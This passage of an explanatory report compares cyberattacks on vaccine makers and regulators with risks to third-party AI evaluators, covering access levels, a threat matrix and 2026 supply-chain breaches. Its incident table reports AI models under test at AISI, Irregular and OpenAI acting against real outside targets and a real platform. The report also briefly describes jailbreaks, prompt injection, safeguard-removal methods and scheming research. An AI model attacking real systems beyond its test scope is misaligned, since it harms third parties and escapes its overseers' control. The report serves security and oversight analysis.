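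NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds of arriving, 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. It encrypted their data and left the machines unusable.

Merck could not fill some orders in some markets. The temporary shutdown and higher-than-expected demand also left it short of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. Merck therefore borrowed doses from a stockpile for children kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

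Merck (2017) reported that the borrowing reduced its sales by about $240 million in the third quarter. Gardasil sales that quarter were $675 million, so they would have been around $915 million without the borrowing. Merck said it returned doses worth about $115 million in the fourth quarter, which cut the net reduction for the year to $125 million. It planned to return the rest in the second half of 2018.

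These figures measure the shortage in dollars, not in doses or missed vaccinations. They also overstate the attack's effect, because the unexpected demand caused part of the shortage. Merck has not published a separate figure for each cause.

Merck's other losses were larger. Its annual report, the *2017 Form 10-K*, put lost sales from unfilled orders at about $260 million in 2017 and projected another $200 million in 2018. Manufacturing and repair costs came to $285 million after insurance payments. The total was about $745 million, not counting the borrowed vaccine.

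The damage could have been worse, but Merck continued to ship products throughout, and the attack did not affect its contract manufacturers. The public stockpile made up for at least some of the missing Gardasil. A COVID-19 vaccine developer would have had less protection from a similar stoppage in early 2021, because governments were using doses almost as fast as factories could supply them.

### Was NotPetya a crime or a state attack?

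American prosecutors blame Russia for NotPetya, which looked like ransomware. It displayed a message offering a key in return for payment, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. In October 2020 prosecutors brought charges, still unproven, against six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which is also accused of running the website that published athletes' medical records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that four of them developed parts of NotPetya. It lists "a large U.S. pharmaceutical manufacturer", almost certainly Merck, among three victims that together lost nearly $1 billion.

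The question of who was responsible became important when Merck claimed on its insurance. Most of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by governments and their agents. Kroll, a security consultancy hired by the insurers, concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. The insurers had a financial reason to blame a state, and the two sides disputed the attribution in court.

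The judges who ruled for Merck in May 2023 did not decide whether Russia was responsible, so their ruling is not evidence either way. New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE* explains that the insurance exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian accounting-software company, whoever was behind it.

### Reports of Chinese spying in Spain and India

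On 18 September 2020 the Spanish newspaper El País reported that Chinese hackers had stolen information from Spanish laboratories working on a COVID-19 vaccine. It was unclear what the hackers had taken, when they had taken it, or how important it was, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers ‘Stole Data From Spanish Vaccine Labs’*.

Spain's intelligence chief, Paz Esteban, said publicly that there had been "a particularly virulent campaign" against vaccine laboratories in Spain and elsewhere. Her statement is better evidence that the attacks happened than that China was behind them. The claim that the attacks on Spain came from China rests on a newspaper's unnamed sources, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese hackers target Spanish Covid-19 vaccine research* (2020).

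Two months earlier, American prosecutors had charged two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with looking for weaknesses in the networks of US companies developing COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. The indictment also listed Spain among the countries where the pair had attacked companies over more than ten years, according to OCCRP's *Chinese Hackers Indicted for Stealing U.S. Data on COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). This makes the Spanish report more plausible, but nothing public connects the two men with the Spanish laboratories.

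The Serum Institute of India made AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Bharat Biotech, another Indian manufacturer, made one it had helped to develop. On 1 March 2021, Reuters reported a claim by the security company Cyfirma that APT10, a Chinese state-backed group, had targeted both companies in the preceding weeks. Dawn's *Chinese hackers target Indian vaccine makers SII and Bharat Biotech* (2021) carried the story and noted that China and India were both selling or giving vaccines to many other countries, which would give China a commercial and diplomatic motive.

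Cyfirma's chief executive, Kumar Ritesh, said the hackers had found several of the Serum Institute's public servers running vulnerable software. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that he believed they wanted to steal intellectual property. Finding a vulnerable server is an early step in an attack and does not show that anyone got in or copied anything.

*Targeting of Indian vaccine makers* (2021), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' database of state cyber operations, lists China as the suspected sponsor. The entry cites no separate evidence and dates the report to the same month as Cyfirma's claim, so it probably repeats that claim and should not count as a second source.

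### The Oxford laboratory

In February 2021 hackers broke into Oxford University's Division of Structural Biology, which was researching COVID-19. Alex Holden, the founder of Hold Security, found evidence of the breach, and Forbes reported it first. The university confirmed the hack on 25 February and said it had contained the problem.

Reuters noted that the university developed the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine at the Jenner Institute, which is separate from the lab that was hacked. Nobody reported any effect on the vaccine, although headlines about an "Oxford COVID lab" could easily have given the impression that hackers had reached it.

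Login details for some of the Oxford laboratory's systems had appeared online, according to ITPro's *Oxford University COVID lab falls victim to hackers*, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was investigating. *Hackers are selling access to Biochemical systems at Oxford University Lab* (Paganini, 2021) described the hackers as showing off their access and reportedly trying to sell it. A sale suggests criminals more than spies, because advertising access makes the victim likely to find out and close it. But a state could have been the buyer, and the attackers' identity and purpose were unknown when the attack was first reported.

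### How much of the disruption was criminal?

Six of the nine cases interrupted the victim's operations, if only for a few hours. Ransomware caused the interruptions at Hammersmith Medicines Research, ERT and Dr. Reddy's. It may also have caused those at Fareva, Siegfried and Americold, since sudden failures across a company's systems are typical of ransomware, but the available reports do not confirm this. Neither of the cases blamed on China involved a reported interruption.

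Criminals had a financial reason to attack medical organisations in 2020. The University of California San Francisco's medical school paid attackers $1.14 million that summer, according to BioSpace. A gang can make money from any company that urgently needs its computers, without knowing or caring that the company is helping to make a vaccine.

Ransomware is usually strong evidence of crime, though a ransom demand can be misleading, as it was with NotPetya. Maze is the only attacker identified by name in the three confirmed cases. The conclusion that criminals attacked ERT and Dr. Reddy's is based on the type of malware and the lack of any evidence that a state was involved.

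The nine cases also cannot show what share of all attacks on vaccine partners were criminal, because espionage is much easier to miss or conceal than a factory closure. A listed company may have to tell its investors about a closure, as Dr. Reddy's did.

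## Why might a state attack an AI evaluator instead of the developer?

A state might attack an AI evaluator because it expects weaker defences there, or because the evaluator holds something the developer lacks, such as confidential test results from several rival companies. A state that wants its own copy of a model would usually do better to attack the developer, since few evaluators seem to hold the files needed to run one. The choice therefore depends largely on how much access developers give evaluators.

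### Who tests AI models from outside

Developers do much of their safety testing themselves, but they increasingly let outsiders check the results, try other methods and supply expertise the developers lack. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives four examples. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR measures how well AI can do substantial general-purpose tasks. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and AVERI on auditing for security and safety.

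Government testing bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025, its mandate has also included looking for security weaknesses and hidden "backdoors" in US adversaries' AI systems.

### What an evaluator may hold

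The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes what a tester needs and keeps. AISI gets access to some models before their release, so it sometimes has working credentials for a product the public cannot yet use.

It also asks for a "helpful-only" version of each model, which, unlike the released version, has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers want it because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal. A thief would also want a version that doesn't refuse, and would still want it after the model's release because the public never gets that version.

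AISI also tries to defeat the safeguards on the ordinary version, so its files contain methods for removing them. Anyone who obtained those files could use a method until the developer fixed the weakness it exploits. AISI warns that evaluators may also produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received, for example by giving a model extra training or connecting it to new tools.

The tests themselves are sensitive. AISI tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It often uses AI models to mark the answers, so experts write out in advance what a correct answer must contain. If a question is about a dangerous process, the marking scheme could be more useful to a thief than the question. The danger is smaller when AISI uses a harmless task in place of the one it is concerned about. AISI also studies how an attack might unfold, which often requires highly sensitive information about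 particular methods and the groups that might use them.

Finally, an evaluator that works with several companies holds the results for each of them. AISI drafts its reports before it gets access to a model, then fills in the findings, so an intruder could also find unfinished reports. Few evaluators are likely to hold everything on this list. A small group that tests only for scheming doesn't need chemistry questions, and a private company has less reason than AISI to hold a government's information about hostile groups.

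### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels, following a scheme by Jacob Charnock and others.

An evaluator with black-box access sends questions to the model and sees the answers, much as a customer does, and receives only basic documentation. This is enough to find many weaknesses, but not always to explain them. Testers can try only a limited number of questions, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose.

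Grey-box access shows an evaluator part of what happens inside a model. The evaluator may see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The developer also provides more detailed documents about how it trained the model and the results of its own tests.

An evaluator with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The evaluator can also inspect the training data, the model's design and the developer's internal findings. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

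The access levels describe how deeply a tester can examine a model, which doesn't quite match how much harm a thief could do. An evaluator who can only send questions has black-box access, even if the model is the helpful-only version. A thief who stole that evaluator's password would learn nothing about the model's design but could use a capable assistant that rarely refuses. AISI's list of what it needs for good tests includes the helpful-only version, control over the safeguards and the ability to fine-tune. That is roughly grey-box access, and the list does not mention the weights.

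### RUSI's threat categories

To find out what could go wrong at each level, Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. They describe seven categories of risk:

- Model theft means acquiring a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers.
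- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods to build something similar.
- Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for example by inserting a backdoor or removing its safety controls. The change affects everyone who uses that copy afterwards.
- Safety bypass, or jailbreaking, means tricking the model into ignoring its safety training without altering it. It includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read.
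- Accidental exposure means that someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise means that attackers get in with an outsider's login details.
- Access persistence means that an outsider's access stays active after the agreed period, so attackers can exploit it.

The paper adds weaponisation as a possible outcome, in which attackers use the model's abilities to cause harm in the real world.

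Credential compromise and access persistence are the categories closest to the earlier cases. The hackers who read athletes' medical records used an account that the International Olympic Committee had set up for a single event, with a password it had sent by email. Hackers could use an evaluator's login for a three-week test in the same way if it was sent by email and nobody cancelled it afterwards.

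### The Access–Risk Matrix

The paper's main product is a matrix rating how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The text mentions six types of access in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from test results. A dash marks unrated combinations.

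| Type of access | Model theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
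| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The table rows for sending queries and for test data and results matter most for an ordinary evaluator. Sending queries rates only "medium" for theft because distillation takes a great many queries and produces only an imitation of the model. Test data and results rate "high" for accidental exposure, and they also help with a safety bypass because they record which attacks worked.

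Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and the ratings support this. They also conclude that queries and test results carry the lowest overall risk. The ratings support this less well, because queries and test results each have one "high" rating and system settings have none. Hurel and colleagues stress that even low-rated access can help an attacker look around before attempting something more serious.

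The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often attacks succeed. Many of the paper's examples come from settings other than third-party testing, and its authors acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which develops models that outsiders test, supported the project, although the views are the authors' own. The paper excludes government testers, so the ratings may not apply to AISI or CAISI.

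The vaccine and doping cases show that the categories omit an attacker who steals an evaluator's findings in order to publish them. The matrix treats the exposure of test results mainly as an accident, and their value to an attacker mainly as technical. The people who leaked the EMA's emails apparently wanted to influence the public, and for that purpose an email from a worried official was more useful than the recipe for the vaccine.

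### What makes an evaluator attractive

An evaluator may hold secrets from several companies, as the EMA did. An intruder who broke into an evaluator with four clients could compare four unreleased models without breaking into each developer. AISI tries to limit this risk by giving each major company and each pre-release test a code name, and by restricting files to named groups of staff. These measures would slow an intruder with one employee's login but would not help much against one with administrator rights.

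Some information exists only at the evaluator. To protect the integrity of its tests, AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its test questions, and it does not tell them its full methods. A spy who wanted the questions would therefore gain little by breaking into the developer. A state could use the questions to prepare its country's models for the test, so that they scored well without being safer.

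Some states have a more direct motive to attack CAISI, because it assesses foreign AI systems for hidden functions and security flaws. American developers do not hold the results of those assessments. A government whose companies made the systems would be in a similar position to Russia when the World Anti-Doping Agency and the chemical weapons inspectors were investigating it. Such a government might want to know what the testers had found before they published it, or to discredit them afterwards.

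A state could also use an evaluator to get into a developer's network, because developers trust their contacts at evaluators. AISI asks for regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the employees who know most about evaluating the model. As with the EMA's correspondence, an intruder who read AISI's email could use it to deceive those employees. For example, the intruder could send them a message about a failed test from a real tester's account, with a malicious file attached.

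The argument that evaluators have weaker defences than developers is plausible but poorly supported. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two. Third-party evaluation is a young field, and Hurel and colleagues report that security expectations are inconsistent and that no shared international standard exists for giving outsiders access. A small non-profit is unlikely to spend as much on security as a company that regards its models as its most valuable property. However, AISI built its systems with help from the British government's security experts and regularly hires or assigns people to try to break in, so it could be harder to break into than some developers.

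### When the developer is the better target

A state that wants to build its own version of a model needs the weights or detailed knowledge of the training methods, and the developer has both. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he had stolen information about the computing systems on which Google trains its AI. If the allegation is true, the secrets came from an insider at the developer, not from an evaluator.

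A state does not need an evaluator's access to distill a model either, once the model is on sale. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models by sending automated queries through the ordinary service. For distillation, an evaluator's login is more useful than a customer's account only before the release, or if it gives access to a version that customers cannot use.

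A head start of even a few weeks could justify an intelligence operation, because the models that worry governments most are those that can find flaws in software. A state with early access to such a model could look for flaws in its rivals' systems before the rivals had used the same model to find and repair them.

Attacking a government testing body also carries political risks, because the state's intelligence services may trace the attack and its government may retaliate. A private evaluator has less of this protection, though governments sometimes defend organisations other than their own, as the Dutch, British and American governments did after the attacks on the anti-doping and chemical weapons bodies.

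### An example with invented numbers

Even if each partner holds little, having many of them raises the chance that at least one will be breached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers have a 2% chance of breaching a developer in a given year and an 8% chance of breaching each of its five partners. If the breaches are independent, hackers have about a 34% chance of breaching at least one partner that year. The real numbers could be much higher or lower.

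The developer escapes with a probability of 0.98, and each partner with a probability of 0.92. The probability that all six escape is 0.98 × 0.92⁵, or about 0.65. The chance that hackers breach at least one of them is therefore:

1 − 0.98 × 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.35, or 35%

Partners account for nearly all of this. Their weaker security is only part of the reason for the increase, since six organisations with a 2% risk each would still have a combined risk of about 11%.

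The calculation assumes that a breach at one organisation does not change the odds of a breach at the others. But partners may use the same software, and an intruder at one may use its email to deceive another. The chance of at least one breach would be 42% if breaches never coincided, and only 8% if they coincided as much as possible, though all six organisations could then be breached in the same year.

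The 35% also counts every breach equally, although a partner usually holds only part of the secret. If just one of the five partners had the weights, the chance that hackers would breach an organisation that held them would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or about 10%. If no partner had them, the chance would be 2%, the developer's risk alone.

Suppose a breach of the developer's own systems does 100 units of damage and a breach of any of its five partners does 10. If the yearly chance of a breach is 2% for the developer and 8% for each partner, the developer's expected yearly loss is 2 units from its own systems and 4 from its partners. The partners would then be the larger risk, even though each holds secrets worth only a tenth as much. If a breach of a partner did less than 5 units of damage, the developer's own systems would be the larger risk.

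If a spy can attack only one organisation, and the same percentages describe the chance of success, the expected gain is 2 units from attacking the developer and only 0.8 from attacking a partner that holds 10 units, so the developer is the better target. But if the partner is an evaluator that holds 10 units from each of four developers, the expected gain from attacking it rises to 3.2 units, and it becomes the better target. Pooling can therefore matter more to the choice of target than the weakness of any one organisation's defences.

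### How far the vaccine regulator is a good comparison

The EMA and an AI evaluator both judge another organisation's product using information that the public cannot see. What they receive is very different.

| | The EMA in 2020 | A typical AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Material from the developer | The full submission, including confidential manufacturing data | Usually a login for sending queries, sometimes with further documents |
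| Rival developers | At least two, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna | Often several |
| What a thief gains | Help in copying the product, but no doses | Use of the product, but usually no copy of it |
| Undoing a theft | Nobody can recall a copied document | The developer can cancel a login but cannot recall saved answers or reports |
| Internal discussion | Emails about unresolved problems | Messages, test notes and draft reports |
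| Power over release | Recommends approval; the European Commission decides | Usually none |

The main difference, shown in the first row, is that the EMA had BioNTech's complete file, whereas most evaluators query a model that stays on the developer's computers and never hold its weights. Hackers who repeated the EMA break-in at such an evaluator would learn how the model behaved, but not how to make it. The parallel is closer for an evaluator with white-box access, which sees the training methods as well as the model.

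The AI evaluator is also more exposed than a vaccine regulator in another way, because a stolen login could let the thief use the model immediately, whereas the stolen vaccine papers did not enable anyone to vaccinate people. The developer can end this access by cancelling the login, but only if someone notices the theft. At the EMA, the intruders reportedly had access for more than a month.

Vaccine regulators and AI evaluators are most alike in their internal discussions. Like the EMA officials who wrote about the broken mRNA, an evaluator's staff will discuss alarming results before they can explain them. A thief can find and publish these messages without having the model's weights.

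An evaluator's opinion has less formal weight than a regulator's. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for independent tests to certify that a model was safe. States therefore have less incentive to attack an evaluator to influence a decision, but the incentive grows as governments and companies rely more on outside tests.

### New auditors in the United States

More outsiders will soon have some access to AI developers. On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to have minimum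 standards for internal controls by the end of January.

The accord originally contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dates she lists concerns how the auditors should protect what they learn. The companies have less than a month to choose auditors, which leaves little time to examine the auditors' security.

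The effect on risk depends on what the auditors see and whether the companies all hire the same firm. An auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff would hold far less information worth stealing than one who tests unreleased models. Six separate auditors would give attackers six more organisations to try, while a single firm working for all six companies would be one very valuable target.

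### Government access before release

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directed officials to design a voluntary framework for testing new models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests.

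Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A model could therefore pass from the developer to several agencies, and then to a group of companies, before the public can use it. The order requires appropriate protection against hackers, disloyal insiders and the misuse of intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework.

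The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also says that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their attempts to break the models. The answers would make the government's files more like the submissions that the EMA receives.

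A framework existed by August, but outsiders could not check how it protected this material. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had still not published the framework. A month later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second uncertainty affects the UK's AISI, which relies on access to American companies' models.

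The NSA wants more than the order's narrow definition suggests. In August, one of its top officials said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. An intelligence agency is presumably harder to break into than a small evaluator, but it would also hold more.

Developers may find it difficult to refuse an agency access. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but ten days after it appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that these steps made the framework voluntary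 in name only. Conner is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI formally agreed to the request. But if he is right, a developer that doubted an agency's security could not simply decline to give it access.

### European rules

The European Union is pushing developers to give evaluators deeper access to their models. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them for dangerous abilities and test them against attacks. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues explain that this includes, where appropriate, access to the model's internal components and to versions without the usual safeguards.

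The Code does not define what access is sufficient, so a developer and an evaluator can interpret the same promise differently. A cautious developer might allow only queries. A more generous interpretation would give the evaluator access to weights or helpful-only models, and so give a state a reason to attack it that does not yet apply to most evaluators.

Evaluators' access has expanded unevenly. The British government found in September 2025 that evaluators still struggled to get the information they needed, partly because developers worried about security and commercial secrets. Some companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. For now, the number of organisations with some access may be growing faster than the amount of access each one has.

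## Have AI evaluators and suppliers been breached?

Criminals have broken into suppliers of AI developers, and unauthorised people have used a restricted model through a contractor. But as of December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a state has breached AISI, CAISI, a private evaluator or the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In the closest cases, suspected Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees in 2024 and to American AI policy experts in 2026.

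Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 were caused by AI models during tests, not by intruders. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets but acted against real ones on the internet.

| Incident | Type | Route in | What was exposed | Evidence on who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarGh0st emails, May 2024 | Suspected state attempt | Malicious attachment | Nothing known | Malware and language traces suggest Chinese speakers |
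| Emails to US AI policy experts, reported October 2026 | Suspected state attempt | Phishing for passwords | Not established | Reported as linked to China |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Breach, probably criminal | Phishing by text message | Contact details of OpenAI customers | No attacker named |
| Mercor, reported April 2026 | Criminal breach | Altered AI software | Possibly AI developers' data and project details | One gang linked to the software, another claims the data |
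| European Commission websites, March 2026 | Criminal breach | Altered security software | Names, email addresses, some emails | Route established with high confidence; known gangs |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Access through a contractor | A contractor's access and a guess | Use of a restricted model | Members of a private online group |
| AISI, July 2026 | Accident | None | Outside people and organisations targeted | Models under test |
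| Irregular, July 2026 | Accident | None | A real website breached | Models under test |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Accident | Not a human attack | An AI platform breached | OpenAI's own AI agents |

### Phishing by suspected Chinese hackers

In May 2024 fewer than ten people received emails about an AI tool, with a zip file attached. The email security company Proofpoint analysed the attachment in its *Security Brief* (2024). Anyone who opened the file saw a harmless document while SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan, installed itself in the background. SugarGh0st lets an attacker control a computer, record what its user types and copy files.

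Proofpoint wrote that the campaign was aimed at AI work in American universities, industry and government. Yet all the recipients seemed to be directly connected to a single leading AI organisation, probably OpenAI. In October 2024, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) disclosed that somebody posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help had sent some OpenAI employees an attachment with the same name. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails sent to work accounts. The hackers also emailed personal accounts, which those systems may not have covered, but OpenAI said the attempts failed.

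The evidence that the Chinese state was responsible is incomplete. Proofpoint's strongest evidence was that SugarGh0st is a version of an older trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and that earlier campaigns by the same group contained traces of Chinese. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on a source it did not name. Proofpoint supplied the image of the email that OpenAI printed, so it may also have been that source. If so, the two companies' judgements are not independent.

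The hackers asked in their emails to be put in touch with "technical personnel", so Proofpoint thought they probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It also noted that on 8 May Reuters had reported American plans to limit China's access to the technology. But the attachment was first seen that same day, according to Proofpoint's list of malicious files, so the news report is very unlikely to have prompted the emails. The hackers may already have known about the plans, though.

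These emails went to a developer, but the second campaign came closer to the people who oversee AI. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China tried to obtain the experts' passwords to learn about American strategy and regulation. The EMA's intruders were reportedly also more interested in governments' plans than in how to make the vaccine.

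A policy expert may correspond with CAISI or private evaluators, so hackers who stole the expert's emails could use them to write convincingly to either. That would be a step towards breaching a testing body, but phishing the people it corresponds with is not itself a breach.

### OpenAI's analytics supplier

Mixpanel measured how people used the website where software developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 8 November 2025 it detected a campaign of phishing by text message ("smishing"), according to Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025). The next day it learned that an attacker had exported customer data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI received a copy of the affected data on 25 November and announced the breach a day later.

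The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. It did not include passwords, payment details, conversations with the models, or the API keys that let software use the models. In December OpenAI clarified that some ChatGPT users were also affected. The company stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

OpenAI did not name the attacker. Criminals often steal customer lists, so the attacker was most likely a criminal, but a spy could use such a list too. OpenAI warned customers to expect convincing phishing emails. Evaluators' staff could have been on the list, since they may use the same website as other customers to reach a model.

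### How altered software reached an AI data company

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP attacked organisations through software they trusted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, together describe how the attack spread:

1. TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a tool that programmers use to scan software for security flaws. The altered tool stole passwords and access keys from the systems where it ran.
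2. The makers of LiteLLM, a free component that connects applications to AI services, used Trivy for their own security checks. They believe that this is how attackers got the means to publish under LiteLLM's name.
3. On 24 March the attackers put two altered versions of LiteLLM on the public index from which programmers install it. These versions searched each computer for passwords and cloud access keys and sent them to a server with a misleading LiteLLM address.
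4. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, was among the victims. It confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but people typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. A steady 3 million downloads a day, for example, would mean about 83,000 in that time. Many of those copies would have been safe, because programmers can specify an older version instead of taking the latest one.

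Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it has some information about how each of them makes its product, much like a contract manufacturer that works for rival drug companies.

An extortion gang called Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reported that it was unclear how the gang got the data, and Mercor did not answer her specific questions about the claim. Security researchers thought that TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$, so Lapsus$ may have used passwords stolen by TeamPCP to get the files.

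The breach is confirmed, but the loss of AI developers' secrets is less certain. Nolan wrote that reports of exposed customer datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported two days later that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. The suspension shows that Meta took the risk seriously, but it could have acted before knowing what was missing. The breach also led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people.

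### The breach at the European Commission

The altered version of Trivy also reached the European Commission, the AI Office's parent body, through an ordinary software update. CERT-EU (2026), which had also helped to investigate the EMA breach, reports that the attackers obtained a key to a Commission account on Amazon's cloud service on 19 March. They used it to create a second key under an existing user's name, which made them harder to notice. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and shut the attackers out the next day.

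By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The account ran the technical side of public websites for 42 Commission departments and services and at least 29 other EU bodies. The stolen data included names, email addresses and almost 52,000 files related to outgoing emails. Most of these were automatic notifications with little content, but some may have contained messages from members of the public.

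CERT-EU had high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The dates matched, the attackers wanted the kind of key that the altered tool stole, and the Commission had been running an affected version. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, attributed the tampering to TeamPCP.

A different gang, ShinyHunters, published the data on 28 March. It is unknown whether ShinyHunters had taken over the access or only handled the extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach*. Investigators of the EMA leak faced a similar gap between the theft and the publication, but here both groups were known by name and had carried out similar criminal attacks before.

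CERT-EU did not list the 42 internal users, so it is unclear from its account whether the AI Office was one of them. Even if it was, a system for public websites is unlikely to have held confidential test results. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. The stolen key could have opened other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU had found no sign that the attackers had entered them. The attackers used a customer's key and did not breach Amazon itself.

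States may use the same route. Hartman (2026), who followed TeamPCP's campaign for the security monitoring service SANS Internet Storm Center, noted that North Korea had been blamed for tampering with axios, another widely used software component. That attack was separate and does not make North Korea a suspect in the breaches at Mercor or the Commission.

### A restricted model reached through a contractor

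In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, so they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. A handful of people in a private online forum started using it on the day Anthropic announced the plan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group collected information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they had access.

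One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group combined this person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If this is right, the Mercor breach did expose something useful about a developer, and tampering with a security tool in March helped the group find a restricted model in April.

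The link to Mercor depends on Bloomberg's reporting, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it. The company said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that vendor or had affected its core systems.

Fortune's article describes people using Mythos, not copying its weights, although the headline called this a leak of the model. These people reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but they had been using it regularly since the day of the announcement and still had access when Bloomberg reported on them.

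David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so it was almost inevitable that somebody would share it. The same risk arises when a developer gives several evaluators a login for a test, because an outsider does not have to defeat the developer's security if someone with access lets them in.

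### The accident at AISI

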